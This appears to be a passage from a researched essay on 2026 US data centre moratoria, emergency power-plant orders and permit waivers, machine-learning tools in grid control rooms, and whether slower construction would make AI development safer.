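By the autumn of 2026, opposition to data centres had spread far beyond dry places. At least 50 of Indiana's 92 counties restrict them (Indiana Public Media, *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers*, 2026). Ortiz (*California cities pull the plug on data centers*, 2026) counts at least 26 bans, moratoria or resolutions that Californian officials had passed or proposed since June. Greenwood (*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided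 by 4 November favoured tighter controls.

The reasons are similar almost everywhere:

| Place | Action in 2026 | Concerns officials named |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Pause of up to a year on permits for sites of 50 MW or more | Electricity bills, grid, water, land, noise |
| Boise, Idaho | Moratorium on very large data centres | Electricity, water, land, noise, heat, emissions |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 135-day pause | Electricity, water, backup generators, air quality, noise |
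| Marshalltown, Iowa | Four-month moratorium | Electricity, water, wastewater, noise, public safety |

Climate appears mainly as a concern about the harm data centres' emissions do to it. The headline of AP's *New York puts yearlong moratorium on new data centers* (2026) mentions climate risks, but when Governor Kathy Hochul announced the pause, she talked about communities, the grid, land, noise and water. In Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the main source of anger is rising power prices.

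Many of these measures block few projects. Boise had no applications for very large data centres when it acted. TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026) notes that a 120-day pause in Pima County, Arizona, does not cover Project Blue, which was already under way. New York's pause exempts projects whose permit applications the state had already accepted as complete. The New York and New Jersey market also has only 657 megawatts of data centres, compared with 11,275 in Virginia.

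The research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 local moratoria against individual projects. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026), the firm expects delays to about 2.3 GW of capacity, including New York's pause. That is about 6% of the 38 GW it forecasts the US will add in 2027, or three weeks of construction at that year's pace. The estimate excludes the Texas permit halt, and the firm thinks a strict statewide ban in a place like Texas could matter much more.

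Axios cites a less reassuring count, in which more than a quarter of the 110 data centres due in 2025 were late. Both figures could be right, because projects also run late for lack of transformers, workers or money. SemiAnalysis rejects similar claims about 2026, and says its forecast for the capacity the largest technology companies are building for themselves changed by only about 1% in six months.

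### Old power stations and missing permits

The federal government has mostly pushed for faster building. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order a power station to run in an emergency, even if doing so breaks environmental limits. During a heatwave in June 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright let Duke Energy run some plants in the Carolinas at full output for about a day, regardless of their air permits.

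The Duke order fits the pattern the claim about AI predicts. Under climate pressure, an official waived a normal check, and the heat explains the decision better than anything else. But the check protected people from dirty air, and the electricity mostly served homes and businesses trying to keep cool. Many people would also call the waiver a sensible trade, since a blackout in extreme heat can kill.

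Wright has used the same power for much longer interventions. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, he ordered it to stay open, and he kept renewing the order into 2026. Staying open had cost the plant's owner a net $80 million by the end of September 2025. He also kept two units of the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania running.

The administration said the country was short of generating capacity, and in an April 2025 executive order, Trump named AI data centres as one cause of rising electricity demand. Michigan's attorney general disputed that there was any emergency. Climate was an unlikely motive, because Trump's national energy emergency declaration that January left wind and solar power out of its definition of energy. Some in the administration also supported coal plants close to retirement for reasons unrelated to AI.

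Permits are also becoming easier to get. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, by shortening environmental reviews and opening federal land. The same order revoked one President Biden signed in January. Biden's order would have required companies building AI data centres on federal sites to match their electricity use with new clean power and to cooperate with government evaluations of their models' risks.

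This is the only case here where faster construction removed a check on AI itself. Few companies, if any, had yet been subject to the condition. Trump dropped the clean-power requirement at the same time, so concern about the climate can't have been the reason.

Some developers haven't waited for permits. In 2024, xAI began powering its Memphis data centre, where it trains the Grok models, with portable gas turbines that had no air permits, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need them. The company was trying to catch up with its rivals, and the local grid couldn't supply enough power as quickly as it wanted. Aerial photographs in 2025 showed 35 turbines, and in July the county health department issued a permit for 15.

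That same month, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model, and researchers at other laboratories criticised the omission. xAI published the report in August. Haste could explain both the missing permits and the late report, so a company's willingness to break pollution rules may indicate its attitude to safety. Neither lapse seems related to heat or drought. Eric Schmidt's argument that AI should not wait for climate goals would justify the turbines but not the late report.

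### AI in the control room

Extreme weather could also lead grid operators to rely on AI. Operators must constantly balance supply and demand, or equipment disconnects to avoid damage and parts of the network may lose power. Much of this work has been automatic for decades. Conventional software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds, and devices called relays cut off damaged lines before a person could react.

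Grid operators mostly use machine-learning models for advice. The models forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and Britain's grid operator uses one that estimates solar power from satellite images of clouds. In 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, began working with Google on tools to process connection requests faster. California's grid operator began a trial of software that summarises equipment outage reports for engineers. People in the control room still decide which lines to take out of service and whether to cut off customers in an emergency.

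During a severe storm on 23 December 2022, just before a holiday weekend, temperatures in PJM's region fell extremely fast. PJM's short-term forecasts, which draw partly on neural networks trained on past demand, predicted a peak of about 127 GW, but demand reached about 136 GW. The error resembles FourCastNet's failure on storms stronger than any in its training data, though older statistical methods might also have underestimated the peak.

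Besides the bad forecast, nearly a quarter of the region's generating capacity failed, mostly gas plants. Dispatchers called on reserves and asked the public to save electricity, and PJM avoided cutting off anyone's power. Software making those decisions from the forecast alone might have taken these steps too late.

Data centres themselves caused another failure in July 2024, after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia produced a series of brief voltage dips. Backup equipment at about 60 data centres was set to switch to the site's own generators after several dips in quick succession. Around 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid within seconds, and operators had to reduce generation to keep the voltage from rising too high. The equipment followed a simple counting rule, so this wasn't an AI failure. But storms that damage more lines could trigger more of these sudden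 drops in demand, which will be harder to manage as data centres grow.

No investigator seems to have blamed a major blackout on an AI system. If a grid operator gave AI control of switches during a heatwave before finishing trials of the system, that would be a strong early sign of climate-driven risk-taking, but there seems to be no public case of this. The Virginia incident suggests that doing so could be dangerous even if the software worked as intended, because many reactions that are harmless on their own can add up to a large one.

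### Slower building and safer AI

If moratoria or droughts greatly slowed data centre construction, they might delay dangerous AI. If a year of safety research is worth as much as McAleese guesses, a three-week delay would save nearly five million lives on average.

The estimate assumes that a three-week delay in construction delays superhuman AI by three weeks, which is doubtful. A laboratory short of computers can rent them elsewhere, make its software more efficient or serve fewer customers. It would probably cut the training of its best model last. A delay is also useful only if researchers spend the extra time on safety.

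Electricity shortages could even reduce safety work. Testing a model takes computing power that the company could sell or use for training, so safety teams may have to compete harder for it if shortages make it scarcer. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but *Fortune* reported the next year that the team never received it.

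Restrictions can also change how or where a project is built without stopping it. Texas exempted data centres that make their own power, and IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes private gas generators as a way round the pause. Private generators would protect the public grid but could add to emissions and local pollution. Other projects may go abroad. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates is one of the hottest and driest countries on Earth, and its residents have far less power to block a project than voters in Idaho do. A harsh climate evidently doesn't keep data centres away if there is enough energy and money.

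Moving the computers doesn't necessarily change the rules on testing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and the EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of powerful models sold in Europe. These rules apply to the developer wherever it keeps its machines, so a move from New York to Ohio wouldn't change them. Foreign partners that own the machines might be harder to supervise, though.

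Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that pauses need to come with better data, more transparency and cooperation with residents. To improve AI safety, they would also need to set conditions on the models. A state could refuse to connect a large data centre until the developer let outside evaluators test the models it trained there, much as Biden's order would have required on federal land. The developers that held back training or releases in 2026 did so because of how their systems behaved, which a shortage of water or electricity would not have revealed.
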